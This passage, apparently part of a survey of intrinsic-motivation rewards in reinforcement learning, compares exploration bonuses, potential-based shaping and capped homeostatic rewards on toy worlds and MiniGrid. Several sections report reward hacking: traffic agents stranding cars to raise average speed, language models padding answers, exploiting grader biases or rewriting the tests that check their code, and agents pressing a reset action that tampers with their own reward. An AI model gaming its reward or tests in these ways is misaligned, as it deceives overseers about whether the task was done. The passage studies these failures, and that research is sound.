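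*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to relate several rewards. A negative weight on unpredictable transitions approximates empowerment, while a large positive weight, with the agent's beliefs as the state, approximates information gain. The paper also describes the case in which MOP goes wrong, where a gambler who finds a roulette wheel with a vast number of possible bets will play it forever. The gambler will do this even if he already knows everything about the wheel, because the MOP reward does not depend on what the agent has already experienced. His behaviour therefore stays varied whether or not he learns anything.

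### Comparing what two histories can reproduce

To judge all these rewards by one standard, Viteri and colleagues ask whether one policy's history could stand in for another's. They start with a set of possible worlds, each a complete account of how the environment might respond to actions. The agent does not know which world it is in. A decoder takes the history that policy π has collected and turns it into an imitation of the history that policy ρ would have collected from the same starting point. The decoder can use random numbers, but it has no access to the identity of the world. Its error is

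error = min over decoders of [max over worlds of d(imitation, real history)],

where d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event. An error of 0 means a perfect imitation in every world.

Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for every fixed length of ρ's history, the error falls to zero as π's history grows. If the reverse is not true, π explores strictly better. For example, a robot that has opened all ten drawers and flipped all eight switches in a room can write down what any other robot would have seen there. This includes a robot that spent the day stacking bricks, because both already know how bricks behave. The brick-stacking robot cannot write down what was in the drawers, so the first robot has explored strictly better. Watching a noisy television does not improve exploration under this definition if the agent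 already knows how the noise is distributed, because a decoder can generate noise from the same distribution.

If someone must choose among a finite number of options with payoffs between 0 and 1, using the imitation instead of the real history lowers their best expected payoff by at most the error.

For some pairs of policies, neither is better than the other. In one example, an agent can read only one of two unknown bits, and every later observation is zero. If it reads the first bit with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. No policy is strictly better than any other, and none learns both bits.

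### The alarm machine

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent switches the machine on, it must choose between two permanent modes, inspecting and playing. If it inspects, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. An agent that plays isn't told this, but the display shows it a digit in a random colour, and the digit depends on which of two buttons it presses. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, and its observations alternate between the display and the alarm.

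An agent that inspects can reproduce everything a player would see. It has the same alarm readings, and a decoder can simulate the display because the agent already knows how the display works. The answer from inspecting can't be recovered from a player's history, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may ring later or never, and the history is the same in both cases. Any decoder must therefore give "will ring" the same probability in both, although the true answers are opposite. The best probability is one half, which gives an error of one half. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

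Three rewards prefer to play:

- **Count bonus.** The machine can show only four labels, and the agent earns 1/√(N + 1) for a label it has seen N times before. After inspecting, it sees the label zero at almost every step, so its total over H steps is at most 2√H + 2. A player can spread its observations over more labels and collect at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. Over 1,000 steps, that is at most 65 for inspecting and at least 85 for playing. Every best policy plays whenever the agent scores its reward over 64 steps or more.
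- **Surprise.** Switching the machine on gives 2 bits of surprise on average in either mode. From then on, each display reading gives a player 1 bit, because the colour is random, and gives an inspector nothing. The alarm readings are at least as surprising to the player, so playing is best under every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- **Empowerment.** A player controls the digit, which is worth 1 bit whenever the final reading comes from the display. That averages half a bit per step, against zero after inspecting.

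The empowerment result covers only sequences of actions fixed in advance. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes both this definition of empowerment and a later one in which the agent can react to what it observes as it acts. Viteri and colleagues did not analyse the later version.

The error of one half is for the worst possible world, so it may matter less to a designer who trusts the prior. Viteri and colleagues give "never" a probability of 1/2 and the successive delays 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten readings without an alarm, a player puts the chance of a later alarm at 1 in 1,025. On average, the player has by then learned almost everything it could have learned from inspection. The missing answer is a large loss only for a designer who cares about every possible delay, however unlikely.

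The best policy under information gain also depends on whether rewards are discounted. With any discount factor below 1, inspecting is better because it delivers the answer early. Without discounting, every policy earns an average total of 2 bits, the whole entropy of the prior, because even a player who waits for ever becomes certain. Inspecting and playing then earn the same reward.

### Smaller worlds for variety and compression

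MOP and DIAYN also fail in worlds with five states each. Viteri and colleagues tested MOP in a world where the agent first either reads an unknown bit or takes a move that sends it at random to one of two uninformative states. Nothing varies afterwards. With equal weights on the two entropies, always reading earns 0 and always taking the random move earns 1 bit. The best policy reads only one time in three, which earns log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and its error is 1/3.

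In the DIAYN example, the agent can read the bit or go to one of two labelled states. With two skills, the discriminator can be certain only if the skills never end up in the same state, so at most one of them can read. The agent picks each skill half the time, so it reads with probability at most 1/2, and its error is between 1/4 and 1/2. Some of the best pairs of skills never read at all. The skills are still perfectly distinguishable, which is what DIAYN asks for. (In the earlier three-state example, the policies that maximize the entropy of state visits have an error of one half.)

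The result for compression progress is weaker. Viteri and colleagues fix the compressor and its background knowledge before deciding which of two buttons reveals an unknown bit. In at least one of the two arrangements, some best policy presses the uninformative button. They leave open what happens if the compressor knows the possible worlds.

### Four bits at once or three in turn

Some rewards based on the agent's beliefs can also favor a policy that gathers less information. Suppose four unknown bits give sixteen equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals the first three, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn. The first action is strictly better exploration.

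Now let the reward at each step be the total absolute change in the agent's beliefs. When the agent learns all four bits together, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The probabilities of the other fifteen worlds each fall from 1/16 to 0, which adds another 15/16, for a total of 1.875. When the agent learns one bit, half of the remaining worlds lose all their probability and the other half double theirs, for a total change of 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore earns 3, so the agent gets more reward for learning three bits this way than for learning all four together.

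| Reward at each step, added up without discounting | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change in beliefs | 1.875 | 3 |
| Hellinger: squared change in the square roots of beliefs | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Brier: squared change in beliefs | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |

The absolute reward gives the agent more when its beliefs reach the same end point by an indirect path. If a world matches the first two bits but not the third, its probability rises from 1/16 to 1/4 and then drops to zero, and the agent earns a reward for both changes. Information gain is, on average, the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so the gains from each step add up on average to the total fall, however many steps there are. Squared changes also add up, on average, to a total that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

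With a discount factor of 0.9 or more, the best policies under the absolute and Hellinger rewards still choose the three bits. Each of these policies then has an error of one half, because it can only guess the fourth bit. On the alarm machine, the best policies under both rewards choose correctly even without discounting, when information gain values the options equally. Testing the two rewards only on the alarm machine would therefore not have revealed the problem.

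### When information gain ranks policies correctly

Viteri and colleagues proved that a policy that explores strictly better than another always earns more undiscounted total information gain if the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each of them a positive probability. The same is true of the Brier reward and of any other reward that adds up to the average rise in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

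The proof depends on the probability of the least likely world. If each of sixteen worlds has probability 1/16, the error in any one of them is at most sixteen times the average error, so an agent that drives the average error to zero does the same to the worst-case error. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds and no smallest probability, so the average error can go to zero while the worst-case error stays at one half.

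The guarantee extends to infinite sets of worlds in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a world in the set. The alarm machine also fails this condition. Worlds with ever later alarms converge to a world where inspection indicates that an alarm will sound, but none ever does. The machine cannot behave that way, so that world is not in the set.

Discounting can break the guarantee even when there are only a few worlds. If an agent must choose between 3 bits now and 4 bits one step later, a discount factor of 0.7 makes the later bits worth 2.8, so the agent takes the 3. But on the alarm machine, an agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection because of discounting, so no single choice about discounting suits both cases.

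### A score that rewards every improvement

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that needs no prior and works for any set of worlds, as long as the agent has finitely many actions and observations. They list finite experiments that an agent could carry out from startup, choosing the list so that it approximates every such experiment as closely as anyone likes. For a policy π, ℓ_j(π) is the error that remains in reproducing experiment j after unlimited collection. The score is

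J(π) = 1 − Σ_j w_j × ℓ_j(π),

where the weights w_j are positive and add up to 1. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with every strict improvement in exploration. On the alarm machine, the policies with the highest score are exactly those that always inspect.

No algorithm can calculate this score for every policy. Suppose an agent can either reveal an unknown bit or wait. For any computer program, there is a policy that simulates one more step of the program each time the agent acts, waits while the program is running, and reveals the bit once it stops. If the program ever stops, this policy explores as well as revealing the bit immediately, so it must have the same score. If the program runs for ever, the policy never reveals the bit and scores lower. Anyone who could calculate the score accurately could tell whether any program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.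 The argument applies to every score that respects the ordering and is higher for revealing the bit than for never revealing it. In restricted settings, a designer might still be able to calculate such a score or find a good policy without it.

In this example, ignoring delay also gives a policy that reveals the bit after a million steps the same score as one that reveals it at once, which few designers would accept. The designer must also choose the weights, which determine which missing evidence matters most when the agent cannot collect everything.

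### Planning in 22 sets of small worlds

For short interactions, a computer can calculate the errors directly. Viteri and colleagues did this for 22 sets of four or eight worlds, each with two actions and two observations. They designed seven of the sets, which include noisy sensors and irreversible choices, and generated the other fifteen at random. For each set, they found three-step policies that maximized information gain, the Brier reward or a count bonus. They also found policies that minimized either the average or the largest error in reproducing all 128 deterministic three-step policies, and added a random policy.

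They then tested how well each three-step history could reproduce the hardest of 32,768 four-step policies. Minimizing the average error beat the Brier reward in 18 of 22 sets, tied in two and lost in two. But a policy that minimized the largest error, while earning at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy, beat that policy in 15 sets and lost in six. In 21 of those 22 pairs, neither history could fully reproduce the other, so the winner had made a different compromise rather than explored strictly better.

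In another test, the researchers used the six three-step policies in each set as fixed references. They planned new policies with more steps and counted the sets in which a new policy could reproduce all six references with an error of at most 0.02.

| What the policy optimizes | Sets passed with 3 steps | With 4 steps | With 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 1 | 6 | 10 |
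| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest largest error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The Brier reward and information gain did better than both methods that target the errors directly with four steps, but worse with five. The result also depends on the tolerance. At 0.01, the Brier reward and the average-error method each passed nine sets with five steps. By the fifth step, the count bonus had little advantage over random actions, and none at a tolerance of 0.05, where both passed 12 sets.

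These figures are weak evidence for a new reward. Viteri and colleagues designed the comparisons after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark with ten sets of worlds, a reward based on sixteen target experiments tied with the Brier reward on five sets and lost on the other five, and it failed the test they had set in advance. They do not claim that targeting the errors works better in general.

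### What perfect optimization leaves out

The planning study gave the computer an exact description of every possible world, and the theorems assume that the agent already has the best policy for its reward. An agent in training has neither. It tries both modes of the alarm machine before settling on one, and if it trains on the same machine throughout, its training data may contain the answer even though its final policy never looks for it. That may be enough for a designer who wants the data, but not for one who wants to send the trained agent to investigate a new machine. Imperfect training can also produce a policy that explores better than the best policy for the reward. More training would then make the exploration worse, because the agent would learn to leave the inspection button alone.

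## Adding an exploration bonus to a task reward

The agents in those comparisons had nothing to maximize except an exploration reward. Most designers also have a task, so they train on the task reward plus β times an exploration bonus. If only the task matters to the designer, this sum is a proxy reward, and it can be a poor one for a long time. Consider DoorKey with the visit-count bonus 1/√N, β at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that wanders among places it has visited 10,000 times each still earns 0.01 per step. Wandering for ever is worth

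0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1,

which is the most that reaching the goal can pay. With β at 0.1, wandering loses its advantage after about 100 visits to each place, but the agent then has less reason to look for the key in the first place. Designers often settle this by trying several values of β, and the value that works in one environment may fail in the next.

### When a proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

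J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Policy π′ scores higher under one reward, and policy π scores higher under the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, so raising one never lowers the other.

In their example, a robot can clean any selection of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the designer rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, this proxy reward is unhackable, because raising it never leaves the owner worse off. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. Rewarding all three rooms equally can also fail when their values to the owner differ. Equal rewards are safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot prefers cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together,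 to cleaning the kitchen.

The main theorem is much more restrictive than these examples. Over the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can choose randomly at the start which of two policies to follow. Suppose the task reward and the combined reward agree on the best and worst policies. Under the task reward, a third policy X is as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best policy and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. Under the combined reward, X is as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best. A gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best is then better than X under the task reward but worse under the combined reward. To rule this out, each policy must fall at the same point between worst and best under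 both rewards.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to any set that contains some policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. The result therefore still holds when only policies close to the maximum reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. It does not hold for the deterministic policies of a finite environment, which form a finite set. There, every task reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks some policies differently, as with the forgotten kitchen. But PPO's policies assign a probability to each action, so its training passes through the larger set, where the result applies.

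A fixed bonus therefore makes the combined reward hackable unless it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. The theorem covers Markov rewards in finite environments, so it applies to a count bonus only with the counts frozen at a single moment of training. It also shows only that hacking is possible. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that training is very unlikely to reach.

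### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those five the fall was sudden.

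In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which left the passengers stuck but kept the far more numerous motorway cars moving quickly. This behaviour was hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

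More capable agents sometimes earned a higher true reward. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which raised the score, though a few agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

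In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort similar failures in language models by what the model exploits. A model may pad its answers because the reward favours length, invent reasoning to accompany a guessed answer, exploit the biases of the model that grades it, or rewrite the tests that check its code. The researchers suggest that any score reduces many different behaviours to one number, and that stronger optimization leads the model to the easiest behaviour that scores highly. They offer this as a hypothesis to organize the evidence and did not test it with their own experiment. If it also holds for exploration bonuses, a designer who tunes β on a small agent cannot assume that the same value is safe for a larger one.

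### Proxies that work only for familiar behaviour

The traffic example is puzzling because speed looks like a sensible proxy. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between proxy and true reward in most of their cases, including some where agents hacked the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain that the correlation depends on the behaviour under which it is measured. Designers picture a familiar way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving, and choose a proxy that tracks the true reward under that behaviour, which the paper calls the base policy. Human drivers rarely stop permanently on a slip road, so the correlation under human driving doesn't show whether speed is still a good proxy when a car does this.

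They define a proxy as any reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition provides a threshold, which the one by Skalse and colleagues lacks, and lets a designer call a proxy reasonable even if it doesn't rank every policy correctly.

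It also leads to a guarantee. Measure the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. It grows very quickly when the agent goes where the base policy rarely went. Suppose the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time in a side room and the agent spends half its time there. This alone makes χ² at least 24. With r at 0.8, the proxy reward must then rise by about three standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain at all.

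Laidlaw and colleagues turned the second term into a penalty and trained agents on the proxy minus the penalty. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues had used.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward (ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
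| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three and improved on the base policy. These results use the best of several penalty strengths, judged by the true reward, which a designer would not have in practice.

Penalizing an agent for departing from its old behaviour makes it safer, but the agent then hardly explores. Early in DoorKey, reaching unfamiliar states correlates with progress, because holding the key and opening the door are both new to the agent and necessary for the task. That correlation depends on the agent behaving like a beginner, and it ends once the agent knows the way. The bonus is then largest for whatever the agent has rarely done, where nobody has checked the correlation and the penalty is heaviest.

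### Bonuses that cancel

Another approach is to choose a bonus that cannot change the ranking of policies. Andrew Ng and colleagues described how to do this in 1999. The designer gives each state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state and s′ the next. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

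[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot affect where it starts, so every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount and the policies keep the same ranking. This is potential-based shaping, and it meets the strict condition in the theorem on hackable rewards.

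Suppose that in DoorKey the potential is 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99. Picking up the key earns 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Dropping it on the next step earns −0.5, which discounting reduces to −0.495, so the two actions together earn nothing. With an ordinary bonus of 0.5 for each pick-up, an agent could pick up the key 320 times in 640 steps and collect an undiscounted total of 160. Shaping still rewards the agent as soon as it picks up the key, long before it reaches the goal.

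If time can run out while the agent holds the key and the designer has not set the final state's potential to zero, the agent has an incentive to end the episode holding the key, whether or not it has opened the door.

### Potentials over the agent's whole history

A potential that depends only on the current state cannot reward novelty, because the state does not record where the agent has been. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential φ depend on the whole history h, as in the Bayes-adaptive process where the agent's knowledge is part of the state. The bonus after step t is

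γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

The potential might be the number of different places the agent has visited, or the agent's certainty about how its environment works. Lidayan and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best over the agent's whole lifetime. They also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is an environment in which the bonus makes the best learning algorithm worse at the task.

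They tested the first result on a problem with two slot machines, which pay out with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The agent has ten pulls and does not know which machine is which. An outer training process searched for a good strategy. To encourage the agent to settle on a machine sooner, they counted how many times it had pulled whichever machine paid out first. When this count was used as a plain reward, the agent learned to stick with that machine regardless of what followed. If the first pull pays out, there is a 10 per cent chance that it was on the poor machine, so sticking with it is sometimes a mistake. When the same count was used as a potential, it sped up learning, and the agent still converged to the best strategy.

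Most agents have no outer process searching over learning algorithms. They learn a policy that maximizes the return of a single episode, and within an episode the history potential does not cancel completely. A policy that visits more new places ends the episode with a higher potential and keeps the difference. Lidayan and colleagues proved that this advantage eventually becomes negligible under three conditions:

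- The potential has an upper limit.
- It never falls during training.
- All episodes have the same length, or the agent receives the rest of the bonus at once when an episode ends early.

A potential that never falls and has an upper limit can rise noticeably only finitely many times. After the last such rise, no policy can gain much from the bonus, so the policy with the highest combined return is also nearly the best for the task.

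In their test, for example, one of 100 levers gives a reward of 10 and the rest give nothing. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. When the agent has tried k levers, a new one earns a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k, or 0.9 − 0.1k, and a familiar one earns −0.1k, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns a bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer affects its choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the rewarding lever. An alternative bonus was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. Rotating through ten levers earns at least 23 per step from that bonus, compared with the reward of 10 from the rewarding lever, and agents kept switching between that lever and others.

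| Bonus | Best learning algorithm unchanged? | Best policy for an episode unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a score of the current state | Yes | Yes, if the final potential is zero |
| Change in the number of places visited | Yes | Nearly, late in training |
| Change in the best result so far | Yes | Nearly, late in training, if results have a limit |
| Change in the latest prediction error | Yes | No guarantee, because the error can fall |
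| Prediction error or visit-count bonus, paid outright | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Lidayan and colleagues say that count-based rewards and information gain fit the conditions naturally, but this depends on the choice of potential. The total visit-count bonus has no upper limit, so a designer needs a bounded substitute, such as the number of places visited. An agent's certainty can also fall after a surprising observation. For curiosity, they propose splitting the reward in two. One part is a potential based on a fixed model's error in predicting the current state. The other is based on the best accuracy the learning predictor has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching a noisy TV cannot raise that accuracy for ever.

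A bonus that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy may still not help an agent learn. In MountainCar, the task reward is −1 per step until the car gets out of the valley. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the agent directly for the car's distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a potential removed this problem but did not help the agent learn, perhaps because it lost as much reward when the car rolled back down as it had gained from the climb, and the car has to roll back to build up speed. A smoothed record of the greatest distance so far worked better, since rolling back does not lower it. Agents with this bonus reached the goal sooner than agents without one.

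These guarantees suit a designer who wants the agent to search for a task reward. They require the bonus to stop influencing the agent, so they don't suit a designer who wants exploration to continue after the agent has mastered the task.

### Three bonuses on five maps

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tested what bonuses and a correction of this kind do to trained agents. Their correction, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), can take any bonus and in theory leaves the best policies unchanged. (An earlier correction from the same group cancels an episode's bonuses at its last step. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent has learned does not become worthless when the episode ends.)

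PPO was run with no bonus, with each of three bonuses, and with a corrected version of each. The bonuses were the visit count, the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, and ICM's prediction error. The researchers trained each version ten times on each of five MiniGrid maps and tuned β by hand. PPO can learn on four of the maps without a bonus, so they could compare the other versions with its ordinary behaviour there.

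On the small DoorKey map, two of the ten runs without a bonus failed. Agents reached the maximum reward sooner with any of the three bonuses, and soonest with the count bonus, although two runs with the entropy bonus also failed. The correction slowed learning on this map. On the large DoorKey map, only agents with a count bonus learned the task. They did so in four runs without the correction and six with it.

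In FourRooms, where the agent has to find a goal in one of four connected rooms, every bonus, corrected or not, lowered average reward, except the corrected entropy bonus. Maps of where the agents spent their time suggest that the uncorrected entropy and prediction-error bonuses kept them searching within rooms when they should have moved on. The correction brought the routes of the prediction-error agents closer to those of agents without a bonus, but it backfired with the count bonus. In the layout that the researchers examined, agents with the corrected count bonus explored the other three rooms and rarely went near the goal.

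RedBlueDoors requires the agent to open a red door and then a blue one. Agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs, and agents with the count or prediction-error bonus learned the task in all ten. With the entropy bonus, agents learned to open the red door but tended to ignore the blue one. With the correction, they found a near-optimal policy in seven runs. But the correction reduced the number of successful runs with the count bonus from ten to seven. With ten runs each, differences of this size could be due to chance.

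Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also measured how far each agent's final movements differed from those of agents without a bonus. A score of 0 means that the agents being compared spent the same amount of time as each other on every tile, and 2 means that they never visited the same tile. Each cell gives the score without the correction, then the score with it.

| Bonus | DoorKey (small) | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
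|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Action entropy | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

The correction raised seven of these twelve scores, although it should have lowered them if it had simply removed the effect of the bonus. A higher score is not always a bad sign, because agents without a bonus often followed clumsy routes, and in the empty room the corrected entropy agents found the ideal path. The table also lacks a score comparing two groups of agents that both trained without a bonus, which would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

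The theory behind GRM concerns the best policy, which these agents had probably not reached. It is unclear how much training they had, because the paper gives figures of 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames. The settings it lists, 1,000 rounds of 128 frames in 16 parallel copies of the environment, work out to about 2 million.

### A reward with a cap

A simpler safeguard is to limit how much reward the bonus can ever add. If completing the task gives more reward than this limit, the agent should never gain by neglecting it. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with a homeostatic reward, in which needs build up over time and the agent is rewarded for relieving them.

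The agent has three needs, each between 0 and 1 and starting at 0.5. Seeing a view that is new in the current episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object relieves the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door relieves the need to open. All three grow by a small amount at every step. The drive D is the sum of their squares, so it starts at

D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

The reward for a step is the fall in the drive, D_t − D_{t+1}. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to

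(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The drive cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed 0.75. The same cap holds with discounting, because the total is 0.75 minus a weighted sum of the later drives. When γ = 1, this reward is potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, except that the final drive does not cancel.

An agent that fails at DoorKey therefore earns at most 0.75 in total. The shortest solutions take a median of 17 steps out of 640, and an agent that reaches the goal in 17 steps earns 0.976 from the task alone, before discounting. Metoyer computed shortest solutions for 200 layouts and replayed them with the full reward. When needs grew by 1/160 per step, the lowest discounted total was 1.42, well above the 0.75 limit for an agent that fails.

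Metoyer then gave the agent a way to tamper with its reward. MiniGrid's "done" action normally does nothing in DoorKey, but in the new version it set all three needs to zero. The cap still holds, since zero is an allowed value of the drive. In the best solutions Metoyer found for this version, the agent takes the action once or twice and still reaches the goal, for a total of at least 1.46.

PPO did not find them. Agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. (Normalization here means that PPO rescales its estimates of how good each action was within every small batch.)

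| Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Runs solved without reset | Runs solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door, the agent solved the task in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it. With the task reward alone and normalization on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. The capped reward thus helped at the slower growth rate unless the agent could satisfy its needs directly, in which case it was worse than no extra reward.

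The failed agents did not overuse the reset action. At the slower growth rate, they pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would. Their behaviour was generally close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes, opened the door in about one in six, and usually ran out of time. Even so, their needs stayed low, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the capped reward.

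Charging for each press solved the problem. The table covers growth of 1/160 with normalization on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A random agent uses the reset action about 91 times in a full episode. With a penalty of 0.1 per use, it loses about 9 points, far more than the 0.75 it can earn by relieving its needs. Even with this penalty, agents that had the reset action learned more slowly than agents without it.

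### A wrong optimum and a missed one

Two different faults can make an agent neglect its task, and they need different repairs. In the first, the best policy under the combined reward is a bad one. In Metoyer's experiments, for example, one bonus gave a fixed reward for every pick-up, with no cap. All 20 agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again, about 297 times per episode, and received 77 from the bonus. Reaching the goal gives less than 1, so ignoring it was optimal under that reward. A better training algorithm would make this worse, so the designer has to change the reward, for instance by turning it into a potential.

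In the second case, the best policy is good but training fails to find it. The agents with the reset action earned a total reward of about 0.7 when they could have earned twice as much. Proofs about the best policy do not prevent this failure, because the capped reward already favoured solving the task. The designer has to improve the learning algorithm or make the distraction less attractive to an agent that has not yet learned much.

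Metoyer's calculation of the best solutions assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, whereas the agents trained with PPO saw only a small area around them. The reward is still flawed, because agents with the same limited view reliably solved the task without the reset action, and agents could have followed the same policies when it was available.

Agents also repeatedly dropped and picked up the key under the capped reward when needs grew quickly. This happened in 9 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. In an earlier set of runs at 1/20, agents that did this had an average discounted total of −0.94 because the other two needs stayed near their maximum, and they too had missed a better policy. The behavior disappeared when Metoyer switched normalization off, but then PPO could not learn DoorKey from the task reward alone in any of 20 runs.

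It is unclear why PPO fails. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent already collects most of the capped reward, so it learns little from that reward except when to press. Each press brings immediate relief, while the goal gives reward only rarely, so the relief may outweigh the occasional success in PPO's updates. Metoyer did not test this explanation. All the runs also used essentially the same PPO settings, including the strength of the entropy bonus, which matters for agents whose actions are nearly random.

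### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the main rounds of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed. One failed hypothesis was that a penalty of 0.1 per press would leave the agents distracted, with about 3 of 20 solving the task, but all 20 solved it. Another was that agents would also repeatedly drop and pick up the key in KeyCorridor, with 12 of 20 doing so at the fastest growth rate. Agents did this early in training, but by the end only 1 of 80 still picked up the key repeatedly, and that agent also solved the task.

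Attempts to explain the habit were no more successful. A formula based on growth, discounting and bonus size implied that a discount factor of 0.95 would nearly eliminate it, but 7 of 10 agents developed it, as many as before. Metoyer also suspected that agents developed the habit before they found the goal. If so, starting some of them in the goal room early in training should have helped, but 10 of 20 developed the habit, compared with 9 of 20 without this change.

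Another failed prediction changed the explanation of the reset action. Metoyer had expected a sizable share of the failed agents to have partly learned the task before losing it. Almost all of them had reached the goal by chance at some point, but only 7 of 77 had made real progress and then declined. The other 70 had no skill for the reset action to displace.

The capped reward also did little for exploration itself. Metoyer had expected needs that grow back to speed agents up, but agents learned no faster with them than with needs that stayed satisfied. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, agents solved the small DoorKey map in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew back slowly and in none when it grew back faster. With a count bonus that restarts each episode, they solved it in 17. Most of the earlier benefit had come from the rewards for handling the key and the door, two steps that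 Metoyer already knew the task required.

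## Rewards found by search or learned from experience

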